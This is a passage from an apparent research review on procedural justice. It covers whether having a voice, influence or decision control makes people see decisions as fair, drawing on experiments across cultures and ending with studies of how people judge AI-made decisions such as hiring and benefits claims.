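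The Swedish results give little support to the view that good outcomes are enough. People there cared much more about outcomes than about procedures, but the outcome they cared about was winning. The agency could therefore make itself more popular by paying people who don't qualify, which nobody who defends the system for its accuracy would recommend. If the agency can't grant more than 50,000 claims, it can't give the remaining claimants what matters most to them. It can only change how it treats them, and the classroom experiments suggest that this would make the process seem fairer to them without making them much more willing to accept the result.

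People might care less about speaking if they knew the decision-maker was very rarely wrong. Lind, Kanfer and Earley didn't test this, and neither did Hildreth and colleagues, Kleine and colleagues or Esaiasson and colleagues, because none of them varied the decision-maker's accuracy. An agency could find out by telling some claimants its error rate and others nothing, letting half of each group speak, and comparing how those it refused reacted.

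## Voice without influence, and voice with control

The students who spoke too late to change their work goal still thought the procedure was fairer than the students who never spoke did. This may surprise anyone who has sat through a public consultation on a plan officials had already settled. Many political thinkers hold that a say without power is worth very little and can even be an insult, because it lets officials claim to have listened.

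### Rungs on a ladder

Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) gave this complaint its best-known form. She ranked eight ways of involving poor Americans in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes by how much power each gave them over the result. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. In one case, a father complained to a local agency's board after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died, and the board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called this tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a share of the power to decide.

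Voice on its own belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, which she called a "window-dressing ritual" if officials offered nothing else. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents at a meeting that it was an example of participation in planning. The residents had played no part in drawing up the proposal. They could raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

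Arnstein also describes a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners and residents agreed to create credit institutions instead. So people without a veto can sometimes change a plan by telling officials something they didn't know. Arnstein objects that nothing obliges the officials to take notice.

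She designed the ladder for programmes that affect whole neighbourhoods. It fits individual claims badly because claimants on the top rung would decide their own claims, and very few would reject them.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a kind of power that would suit her better. In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Every state has to interfere in people's lives, and Pettit argues that to make its power different from a master's, people need both elections and the ability to contest what the government does before independent bodies that can overrule it. They needn't always win, but someone who loses a fair contest can see the result as bad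 luck rather than as another person's will imposed on her.

On this view, an agency that listens but may ignore what it hears is like the kindly master. If a tribunal could overturn a refusal, the claimant would have more than voice, because she could force a second decision that the agency didn't control. She still wouldn't have decision control, because the tribunal would decide. Even the power to force a second decision can fall short of effective contestation. Australian tribunal members rejected averaged debts in more than 400 Robodebt cases, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

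Neither Arnstein's argument nor Pettit's depends on how people feel. If the New Haven residents had gone home delighted, Arnstein could still have called the meeting a ritual, and their delight might have made it worse. But critics of consultation often add that people notice when their input has no influence and resent it, a claim psychologists can test.

### When speaking makes things worse

Robert Folger and three colleagues reported some evidence for this in 1979. In their experiments, people received an unfairly small share of a reward, and some had been able to give their opinion before the decision. Having a say generally made people more satisfied with their share, but it could make them less satisfied when they learned that a peer also thought the share was unfair. Folger called this the frustration effect. A likely explanation is that people who have spoken and lost can usually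 suppose that the decision-maker had a good reason, but once they hear that others agree with them, they can more easily conclude that they were ignored.

In *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008), the political scientist Stacy Ulbig used survey data to separate people's sense that they had a voice in government from their sense that this voice had any influence. Having a voice was associated with greater trust and satisfaction when people also felt influential. A voice that people thought had no influence did little good and could be associated with more negative views. In *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), the OECD also calls political voice a key driver of trust, drawing on a 2025 survey of whether people feel able to influence government decisions.

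Surveys like these can't show which came first. Someone who already distrusts the government will probably say that it ignores people like her, even if it has just adopted her suggestion. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets influence. Menke (1990), in *Voice Content*, had 104 students react to a simulated performance appraisal, and varied both how much influence their comments seemed to have and how fairly the appraiser treated them. Apparent influence and fair treatment each made the procedure seem fairer. The students wrote much the same kinds of comments whether or not they seemed to have influence.

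Menke's result shows that influence adds something to voice, but not that voice without influence does harm. Showing harm requires comparing people who had a say but no influence with people who had no say at all. Lind, Kanfer and Earley made that comparison, and the people who had a say gave higher ratings. Folger's experiments show that people with no say can give the higher ratings, but only in particular circumstances.

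Some researchers have found that influence matters less to perceived fairness than one would expect. In *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice*, Geddes, Merriman and colleagues (2003) asked people to appraise their own written work and promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Participants who appreciated having a say tended to think the process was fair, but their sense of how much impact they had was not significantly related to perceived fairness. Participants rated both their appreciation and their impact themselves, though, and people who like a process may report appreciating every part of it.

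### What a vote adds

Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, compared having a voice with having a vote. They offered 12 high-school classes in Gothenburg about $15 per student, to give to charity or spend on a class activity. In six classes the students decided by secret ballot, and in the other six their teacher decided. Half of the classes in each group first discussed the choice, usually for about 20 minutes. The experimenters made clear that a teacher could choose either option regardless of what the class said. Afterwards, the 215 students rated how fairly the decision had been made, from 1 to 7.

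| | Teacher decided | Class voted |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 3.64 | 6.02 |
| Discussion first | 4.80 | 5.93 |

When the teacher decided, discussion raised the average rating by 1.16 points. A vote without discussion raised it by 2.38 points, about twice as much. Students who had a vote didn't think the procedure any fairer when they could also discuss the choice.

These figures support Arnstein's view that power matters more than talk, but they don't show that talk without power is worthless. The discussions may also have given students some power. Students who took part in one felt they had more influence, which partly explained why they thought the procedure was fairer. They may have been right about their influence, since five of the six teachers chose what most of their class wanted. The students' opinion of the decision itself did not explain the effect of either discussion or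 voting.

Voting also seemed fairer for some reason besides influence, because part of its effect remained after Persson and colleagues accounted for how influential the students felt. One reason may be that every student's vote counts equally, whereas confident students can say more than shy ones in a discussion.

With only three classes in each cell of the table, one unusually popular teacher could have affected the results, although the researchers adjusted for trust in the teacher. The benefit of discussion also fell just short of statistical significance in one of their alternative analyses. These appear to be the same classes that Esaiasson and his co-authors later reanalysed, since the numbers of students match, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence about voice. Village votes in Indonesia provide some separate evidence about voting among adults.

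### The price of control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision themselves. This is difficult because people who keep control usually expect better results from it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate the value people place on control itself from the value of the results they expect.

In their experiment, one participant could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand the decision to a partner. The choice affected both people's earnings. The first participant had to state the minimum effort she would require from her partner to hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a lottery with known chances of various payments to the two people.

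Later, the experimenters offered her the same two lotteries with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the payments, she would have given the same answer for both. On average, people valued the lottery they would have got by giving up control about 17 per cent more. Someone who valued making her own decision at $100 would therefore keep control until giving it up was worth about $117, in effect paying $17 for the right to decide.

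In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to test whether people pay for control over decisions because they want power, independence from others or self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. This makes it harder to apply the results to voting, because a vote gives each person a small share in a decision that still depends mostly on others.

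People may not need much control, however. In experiments that predate the current generation of AI, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether it would depend on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

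In the first study, with 288 participants, only 32 per cent of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions. In the second study, conducted online with 816 participants, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 2. Those in the last group who chose the model adjusted its predictions by an average of 1.33 percentiles, less than the 2 they were allowed.

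People who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, mainly because more of them used it. This is encouraging for an agency whose caseworkers distrust an accurate system. But the participants, like caseworkers, were using a system to judge other people. The high-school students they judged were in the claimants' position and had no say in the predictions. If claimants reacted as the participants did, an agency could win their acceptance with a form of control that hardly ever changed a decision. Arnstein would probably have placed such control on one of the lower rungs of her ladder of participation.

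### Why a late say can still help

Students who spoke after the experimenters had set their goal still thought the procedure was fairer, which needs explaining if power matters this much. Several differences between that experiment and the New Haven meeting might be the reason.

One is candour. The late speakers weren't meant to think they could change anything, whereas the New Haven officials presented a settled proposal as participation in planning. People who know they have no influence may still want to speak for other reasons. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (Barry and Shapiro, 2000) reports two laboratory studies in which these other reasons mattered more to people with a grievance when influence was unavailable. An honest invitation to comment can satisfy those reasons, but a misleading one gives people a grievance they wouldn't have had if nobody had asked them.

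Being candid also means telling people what they could ask for. Surveys in Arnstein's time repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds most. Arnstein thought they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was an option.

A second difference is that the students were dealing with a single decision. Suppose a claimants' group starts out thinking it equally likely that an agency listens and that it doesn't. An agency that listens changes its plans after one consultation in five, and one that doesn't listen never changes them. After one consultation without any change, the group should still think there is a 44 per cent chance that the agency listens. After ten, the chance is about 10 per cent:

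0.8¹⁰ ÷ (0.8¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.10

People can therefore reasonably welcome their first consultation and resent their tenth. Arnstein describes residents who had answered so many surveys that they were demanding a fee. Laboratory experiments on voice rarely last long enough to reproduce this resentment.

Suspicion of bias may matter for a similar reason. The psychologist Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that voice is more likely to cause frustration in workplaces than in courts, because an employer often gains from deciding against the people it consults. In the experiment by Kleine and colleagues, the decision-makers had nothing to gain from any particular split, and players who had been able to speak gave them larger gifts. A benefits agency falls between these cases, because its officials earn nothing by refusing a claim but the government that employs them saves money.

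The best-supported difference is whether people can see that somebody considered what they said. In a 1987 study of people who had dealt with the police and the courts, Tom Tyler concluded that a chance to speak could make a procedure seem fairer even when people had no control over the decision, but only if they thought the authority had considered their views.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage, and the experimenters always showed them a simulated decision that went against their vote. Some had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some could explore a display of other participants' likely positions and listen to recordings of their experiences before seeing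 the decision. Others did both or neither.

The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on their trust in the process. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group reached the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller (0.34) and less certain.

Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, this is a mild version of Folger's frustration effect, though the interview on its own didn't significantly reduce trust. One person who had given an interview but couldn't see the display said that if a vote went the wrong way, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard".

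A vote may also need to be visible to seem worth having. Everyone in this experiment could vote, but one participant who had neither the interview nor the display called the process "some bull". The students in Gothenburg, by contrast, knew who their fellow voters were.

The display let participants see where others' opinions came from, but nobody replied to the arguments they had made in their own interviews. A claimant who writes that her examination took place in a good month wants to know how the agency interpreted that fact, and she can't learn that from other people's stories.

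*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people reacted worse to speaking after a decision than before it, but only when the leader seemed highly confident. The experiments compared late voice with early voice, so they don't show that people would rather have stayed silent. They do suggest that an agency shouldn't present an AI system's refusal as beyond doubt and then invite comments.

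The table sets out the evidence on four arrangements. Of these, voice that must be answered is closest to what Pettit asks for, and researchers have tested it least.

| Arrangement | What the evidence suggests | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | It usually gets the lowest fairness ratings, such as 3.64 out of 7 in the classes studied by Persson and colleagues. Hildreth and colleagues' results suggest that people may mind less if they never expected a say. | Researchers have rarely told participants that the decision-maker was very accurate. |
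| Voice with no influence | People tend to think it fairer than silence, as the late speakers did. It can cause resentment when they have reason to think the authority ignored them. | Few experiments compare it with silence over many decisions, and Ulbig's evidence comes from a survey. |
| Voice that must be answered | People seem to value voice more when they believe the authority considered it. Fulay and colleagues found that showing people the views behind a decision increased trust. | None of these experiments tested a duty to reply to each person's argument, or an appeal to a body that could overturn the decision. |
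| Decision control | A vote got the highest ratings, at about 6 out of 7. People give up money to keep control, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that slight control made them much readier to rely on a model. | The evidence comes from shared choices, economic games and forecasts about other people. Claimants can't decide their own claims. |

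## Does the value of voice hold across cultures?

Most experiments on voice took place in the United States or Western Europe, where people generally expect to be asked what they think. A benefits agency in China, Mexico or Ghana could reasonably doubt that the results apply to its claimants. If people value a hearing mainly because they grew up expecting one, claimants who never expected one may not miss it much.

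Psychologists usually study this question through power distance, a concept from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede for how far people accept that authority is shared unequally and that those who hold it need not consult those below them. Where power distance is high, people may see deciding alone as part of a manager's job and think a manager who keeps asking subordinates for their opinions is incompetent. Voice should therefore matter less to people with high power distance.

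### The new manager

Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies in *Culture and Procedural Justice* (2001). In the first, 136 MBA students at Columbia University and 118 students on international trade courses in China imagined working for a company that had just reorganised. Some read that their new manager repeatedly consulted the staff before making the final decision, and others read that the manager decided alone and announced the result. A third group in each country read nothing about the manager's style. The students said how committed they would feel to the company. The second study compared 183 American business students with 114 Mexican ones, and left out the group that was told nothing about the manager's style.

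| Sample | Commitment, not consulted | Commitment, consulted | Difference | Difference in how involved they felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (1–5): United States | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 | 2.46 |
| Study 1 (1–5): China | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Study 2 (1–7): United States | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 | 4.73 |
| Study 2 (1–7): Mexico | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 | 2.63 |

Consultation increased commitment in all four samples. The increase was nearly three times as large for the Americans as for the Chinese, and about one and a half times as large as for the Mexicans. Almost all the difference between countries came from people whose manager did not consult them. When the manager did consult them, Americans were about as committed as the Chinese or Mexican students.

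The third group in the first study, who knew nothing about the manager's style, helps to explain this. Chinese students in this group scored about 3.5, nearly as high as those whose manager consulted them, while the Americans scored 3.17, roughly midway between the other two American groups. So being consulted seems to have done almost nothing to raise the Chinese students' scores, while learning that the manager consulted nobody seems to have lowered them. Similarly, in Hildreth and colleagues' experiments, voice made the clearest difference when people knew that the experimenter had passed them over.

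The difference between countries in the effect of voice explained only 3 per cent of the variation in commitment in the first study and 2 per cent in the second. A difference with such a low percentage can still matter in practice, because the percentage also depends on how much people differ for other reasons. An employer with offices in New York and Nanjing would probably want to know that consulting people did three times as much good in one office as in the other.

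But the students were only imagining a job, and the two managers may have seemed more different to some students than to others. Brockner and colleagues asked the students how much the manager tried to involve them. The Americans' ratings of the two managers differed by 2.46 points, and the Chinese students' ratings by only 0.66 (last column of the table). The Chinese students read the story in English, which they knew from their courses, and they rated even the manager who consulted nobody at 2.90 out of 5 for involving people.

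Dividing the difference in commitment by the difference in felt involvement gives a rough idea of how much people cared about each point of involvement:

United States and China: 0.94 ÷ 2.46 = 0.38 and 0.33 ÷ 0.66 = 0.50

United States and Mexico: 1.51 ÷ 4.73 = 0.32 and 1.01 ÷ 2.63 = 0.38

On these figures, the Chinese and Mexican students cared at least as much as the Americans about feeling involved, but saw less difference between the two managers. However, when Brockner and colleagues analysed each student's own rating, they found that feeling involved was more strongly associated with commitment in the United States than in China. The difference between the United States and Mexico was not statistically reliable. Neither method is very good, because the divisions rest on small differences between averages and the individual ratings come from a single question. Random error in those ratings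 also hides more of the relationship between involvement and commitment in a group where people's real experiences differ less. The two experiments therefore show that the same treatment had different effects in different countries, but not whether people in some countries wanted voice less or noticed its absence less.

### Is power distance the reason?

Brockner and colleagues also measured each student's power distance, with statements such as "People are better off not questioning the decisions of those in authority". The Chinese and Mexican students agreed with such statements more than the Americans did. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers included two interactions in the same analysis, one between voice and nationality and one between voice and power distance. If power distance was the cause, its interaction with voice should have remained, and the interaction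 between nationality and voice should have disappeared.

In the first study, both interactions disappeared. This shows only that power distance and nationality overlapped too much for the analysis to separate them, although Brockner and colleagues took it as a sign that power distance mattered and nationality did not. Answers to the four questions about power distance were also very weakly correlated within each country. The second study used a better scale, and only the power-distance interaction remained. This is reasonable evidence that power distance matters, though the researchers acknowledge that other cultural differences could also be involved.

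Expectations about having a say can also vary within one country. Brockner and colleagues describe an unpublished American experiment by Greenberg, Eskew and Miles, who told some students that it was normal for students to have a say in grading and told others that it wasn't. Having little say made the process seem less fair, especially to those who thought a say was normal. Since a few minutes of instruction could produce this difference, at least some apparent cultural differences may reflect beliefs about how a particular institution usually works.

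### Real disputes and real jobs

The third study used real disputes instead of imaginary managers. Students in Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute with another person and rated how much voice they had and how satisfied they were with the outcome. The correlation between voice and satisfaction was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. Power distance again seemed to explain the difference better than nationality did.

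In their fourth study, Brockner and colleagues surveyed 253 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China, and asked their supervisors to rate their work. Among the half lower in power distance, employees who felt they had more voice were more committed and more satisfied, more often wanted to stay, and got somewhat better ratings from their supervisors. These correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.38, while none was above 0.08 among the half higher in power distance.

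This is the only one of the four studies in which voice made no detectable difference to a large group. But it was a survey, so contentment may have made employees feel they had more say. One question asked how much "say or influence" people had in their work unit, which is closer to decision control than to a chance to speak.

### Voice and fairness

Lind and colleagues found much less difference between countries when they tested the group-value account in a 1997 paper. In the first study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute. The correlation between having had a voice and thinking the procedure fair was 0.58 in the United States, 0.55 in Germany and 0.54 in Hong Kong. In the second study, American and Japanese students rated several ways of settling an imaginary dispute, and the correlations were 0.45 and 0.48, respectively. In both studies,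 the countries differed in power distance as expected.

The link between voice and fairness also seemed to have a similar explanation across countries. When Lind and colleagues controlled for whether people felt respected, trusted that the others involved meant them well, and thought the process neutral, the correlation between voice and fairness fell from 0.57 to 0.10 in the first study and from 0.40 to 0.03 in the second, which fits the group-value account. But respect was more closely tied to fairness for the Americans than for the Japanese.

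The researchers were reluctant to conclude from this that culture makes no difference. Their studies were correlational and all the participants were students. Most disputes in the first study were also between equals, and only 74 people said they had relied more on a mediator or arbitrator than on persuasion or negotiation. Power distance concerns attitudes to authority, so a quarrel between two students over money doesn't test it very well.

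The German and Hong Kong results in the two papers may come from some of the same students. The samples came from the same two universities, the questions about voice were largely the same, and Kwok Leung and Günter Bierbrauer worked on both projects. Lind and colleagues found that voice was as closely linked to fairness in Hong Kong as in Germany, while Brockner and colleagues found that it was less closely linked to satisfaction in Hong Kong. People in both places may therefore agree that a procedure is fairer when they can speak, but differ in how much this affects their satisfaction.

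Other research gives this idea some support. Silva and Caetano (2016), in *Organizational Justice Across Cultures*, describe a comparison by Blader, Chang and Tyler in which workers in Taiwan were less likely than those in the United States to retaliate over unfair procedures. The Taiwanese workers also judged fairness about equally by how others treated them and by what they could control or gain, while the Americans judged it mainly by treatment. If claimants react similarly, a hearing could seem just as fair in Taiwan as in the United States but do less to reduce anger at a refusal.

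### Voice or consistent rules

People who are high in power distance may mainly want consistency from a procedure, rather than voice. Consistency means that an authority applies the same rules to everyone and doesn't change them without warning. Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014), in *Voice or Consistency?*, expected such people to care about it more than others do.

In one study, 258 students imagined that a new manager was reallocating offices after a merger. Some were told whether the manager had asked for the staff's views, and others whether the manager had followed set criteria. The students came from Austria, Germany and Australia, which the researchers counted as low in power distance, and from seven Asian countries, which they counted as high. Voice strongly increased trust in the manager among students from the first three countries, but its effect among those from the Asian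 countries was small and not quite statistically significant. Following set criteria increased trust by similar amounts in both groups.

In the second study, 161 employees, all in Austria, rated the fairness of two supervisors from 1 to 7. One denied staff any say over cost-cutting, and the other graded presentations arbitrarily. Employees low in power distance rated denying people a say as less fair (2.28) than grading arbitrarily (2.61). Those high in power distance rated the two about the same (2.97 and 2.80).

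Contrary to the prediction, people high in power distance didn't care more about consistency than others did. Consistency mattered to everyone, but some people cared more than others about voice. Even employees high in power distance rated the supervisor who denied them a say well below the middle of the scale. However, Austrians who are high in power distance by local standards may not be by Malaysian ones.

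Students whose manager was consistent and followed set criteria also read that they could trace how the manager had reached the decision and that it came as no surprise. They may have valued being able to understand the decision as much as knowing that the rules were the same for everybody.

### Who takes part in the research

Researchers know much more about some countries than others. Silva and Caetano reviewed 74 papers on justice at work published up to the start of 2014, of which 60 were empirical. The United States appeared in 73 per cent of the empirical studies and sub-Saharan Africa in 3 per cent. Almost half covered only two countries, and a quarter compared China with the United States. Only 19 per cent measured culture. More than half used nationality in its place, which makes it impossible to tell whether a difference between countries comes from power distance, wealth, politics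 or the way people use rating scales.

Wealth and politics may well affect how much people value voice. Silva and Caetano cite evidence that people give more weight to the material side of justice where unemployment and inequality are high. But they also report some agreement across countries on fair ways to choose among job applicants. Interviews, work samples and résumés were the most popular methods in both France and the United States, and people liked methods that gave applicants a chance to show what they could do. That chance is close to voice, since an applicant who does a work sample gives the employer her own evidence.

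Attitudes can also change within a few years. When Kwok Leung and colleagues first surveyed Chinese staff at joint-venture hotels in Shanghai, the staff's job satisfaction didn't depend on how their pay compared with that of foreign colleagues. When the researchers repeated the survey a few years later, satisfaction did depend on that comparison, and the staff thought their pay unfair. These findings are about pay, but expectations about being heard could presumably change as quickly.

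### Village votes in Indonesia

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because people react to real decisions that affect them. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money for roads, irrigation and similar projects. Indonesia scores 78 and Germany 35 on the power-distance index that Summereder and colleagues used, so one might expect Indonesian villagers to be fairly content to let local leaders decide.

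Each village had to propose one general project and one project chosen by women. Normally representatives choose at meetings, which about 48 people attend in an average village of 2,200. Olken randomly selected 17 villages to hold a vote of all adults instead, with only women voting on the women's project. An average of 807 people voted. In both groups, smaller local meetings had already drawn up the list of options, so Olken was comparing a vote with decisions by representatives. His results are about decision control and don't show what happens when people have no voice at all.

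Voting raised ratings of the chosen project's fairness by 0.06 and satisfaction with the programme by 0.10, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of people who planned to contribute their own labour rose from 70 to 84 per cent. The vote didn't change what kind of general project villages chose, though it sometimes changed the location. When Olken adjusted for the type of project, its location and whether the person had wanted it, the increases were still about 0.05 and 0.09. Voting on the women's project somewhat raised women's ratings of its fairness, but not those of men, who couldn't vote on it.

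These results suggest that the villagers valued taking part and not only what they got from it. Local leaders may instead have won people over with promises, since villagers in the voting villages were much more likely to report being lobbied. One village head promised a neighbourhood a future road in return for its support. But Olken found no sign that this was common, and only two respondents said that anyone had offered them anything.

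The vote didn't change people's opinion of the village head or the president, so it seems to have improved their view of the decision but not of the people in charge. It also had a much larger effect in poor villages than in richer ones. Voting raised perceived fairness by about 0.13 in a village near the bottom of the range for household spending, and made essentially no difference in one near the top. This counts against the view that only comfortable people care about procedures. The effect can vary a lot within one country, and Olken couldn't trace this variation to education, religion or previous voter turnout.

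### Police in Ghana and six other countries

Evidence from policing is less encouraging, although most of it concerns fairness in general rather than voice. Many researchers measure police legitimacy with a scale developed by Jason Sunshine and Tom Tyler, which combines people's trust in the police with their sense of obligation to obey them. Tankebe (2009), in *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana*, used the scale in a survey of Accra residents and found no statistically significant relationship between the two parts. Someone might feel she must obey an officer she distrusts because refusing is dangerous. Adding her two answers together would misleadingly suggest that she considers the officer moderately legitimate.

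*Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* also concludes that utilitarian considerations shaped whether people cooperated. But a later survey of commercial drivers in Ghana (Tankebe, Boakye and Amagnya, 2023) found that those who thought the police were fair were more likely to say they would cooperate. *Procedural Justice, Obligation to Obey, and Cooperation with Police* reports that Ghanaian immigrants felt more obliged to obey the police, and more willing to help them, when they thought the police treated people fairly, although police effectiveness still mattered most to their willingness to help. Their opinion of the police back in Ghana affected neither their sense of obligation nor their willingness to help. The contrast with Accra could therefore have as much to do with the police force people were dealing with as with their culture.

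The largest field experiments concern community policing, in which officers try to build relationships with residents, often by holding meetings to hear their concerns. For *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) worked with police in parts of Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda, and randomly chose which areas got the programme. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2021), the trials covered 516 areas, and the researchers interviewed 18,382 citizens and 874 officers. The programme didn't improve trust, make people more cooperative or reduce crime.

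People in these six countries may still care about being heard. Community policing combines several practices, and Kuipers notes in *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime* that the police forces adopted it inconsistently. Residents can't value meetings that never take place or that lead to no change. Still, the trials give an agency good reason to doubt that announcing a consultation programme will make people trust it.

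### What may be universal

The finding most likely to be universal is that people tend to think a procedure is fairer when they can speak. Lind and colleagues found this link in all four places they studied, at about the same strength. Like Brockner and colleagues and Summereder and colleagues, they found no group that reacted reliably worse to being heard. But calling the finding universal is still a strong claim, because the evidence comes mainly from students in a few rich or fast-growing economies, and hardly any comes from Africa or the Middle East.

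How much voice matters clearly varies. It differed between countries, among employees of one Chinese company and among people in Austria. An agency also cannot assume that a fairer procedure will make people more loyal, more satisfied or more willing to obey. Those effects seem to depend more on what people expect from an authority, and perhaps on how competent it is.

Nationality is also a poor guide to what a particular person wants. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages that Brockner and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen American student would score higher in power distance than a randomly chosen Mexican one about 30 per cent of the time. A German student would score higher than one from Hong Kong about 22 per cent of the time. The figure for American and Chinese students is only about 5 per cent, though that study used the least reliable scale. If an agency dropped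 hearings because its country is high in power distance, many of the people affected would mind losing them as much as the average American would. Whether such a country's customs could also make it legitimate to refuse people without a hearing is a separate question, which can't be answered from averages like these.

None of these studies involved a decision by an AI system, and it isn't obvious how power distance would apply to one. A claimant may defer to a senior official because of the official's age, rank or standing, which a computer program doesn't have. But she might equally accept a program more readily than an official because it applies the same rules to everyone. Summereder and colleagues found that people valued such consistency whatever their power distance. Researchers could find out by running the same experiment in several countries, varying separately whether an official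 or an AI system decides and whether the claimant can speak before the decision, and measuring each person's power distance rather than inferring it from nationality.

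## How people judge decisions made by AI

In the classic experiments on voice, a person made the decisions, and the researchers rarely told participants how often that person made mistakes. A benefits agency that wants to replace its caseworkers with a more accurate AI system needs to know how much voice matters to people when the decision-maker is a machine and when it makes few mistakes. Claimants might stop caring about appeals if the system rarely makes mistakes, or they might feel that speaking to a machine is no better than speaking to nobody. Researchers have been testing these possibilities since about 2020, mostly by asking people about imaginary decisions.

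### Does accuracy replace an appeal?

The most direct test is a conjoint experiment in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). A conjoint experiment is a survey that asks people to choose between options whose features vary at random. In this one, 1,919 job seekers in the United States each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by.

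The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Either the AI decided alone or a human made the final decision, after seeing the AI's suggestions or by choosing among the applicants the AI had let through. A system could also offer an explanation, an opt-out that gave applicants a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias. The researchers varied these features separately, so they could measure how much people wanted an appeal at each level of accuracy.

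People chose systems that allowed an appeal 57.9 per cent of the time and systems that didn't 42.3 per cent of the time, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. The table gives the same measure for the other features.

| Feature | Effect on the chance that people chose the system | Change in that effect as errors rose from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
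| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.001 (−0.020 to 0.022) |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.005 (−0.016 to 0.026) |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.010 (−0.011 to 0.030) |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 0.012 (−0.009 to 0.032) |
| Errors cut from 30% to 10% | 0.285 | |

Accuracy mattered to people. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent was worth 0.285, about as much as having a human make the decision. But people wanted to be able to appeal just as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many.

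This is a problem for the instrumental account. Suppose applicants want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, and they think it rescues half of the people wrongly rejected. It would then save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 in every 100 at the highest. Judging by the participants' own choices, each percentage point of error was worth about 0.014, so the appeal should have been worth:

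At 10% error: 5 × 0.014 = 0.07

At 30% error: 15 × 0.014 = 0.21

The value of the appeal should therefore have risen by about 0.14, but it rose by 0.001. At the lowest error rate, people valued the appeal at 0.150, slightly more than the value they would have placed on eliminating the errors (10 × 0.014 = 0.14). This comparison is rough, because average effects don't show exactly how much of one thing people would trade for another, and nobody in the experiment saw an error rate below 10 per cent.

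A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a noisy study can easily miss it. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole confidence interval for each change fell within that limit. The intervals for appeal, the opt-out and the audit all did, and the interval for appeal would also have fit within a limit of 0.03.

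People wanted human involvement slightly less when the system made more mistakes, the opposite of what the instrumental account predicts. The value they placed on it fell from 0.285 at the lowest error rate to 0.239 at the highest. This decline was not significant under a different statistical model, so it may not reflect a real effect.

### Why an appeal might keep its value

One explanation is that people see an appeal as a sign of respect, as the group-value account suggests. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers didn't measure how respected participants felt, and several less flattering explanations also fit the results.

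Wang and colleagues point out that people may doubt whether appeals work at a company whose system often makes mistakes. If people expect appeals to overturn 60 per cent of wrongful rejections at the lowest error rate but only 20 per cent at the highest, they would expect appeals to help 6 in every 100 qualified applicants at both rates. People may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests.

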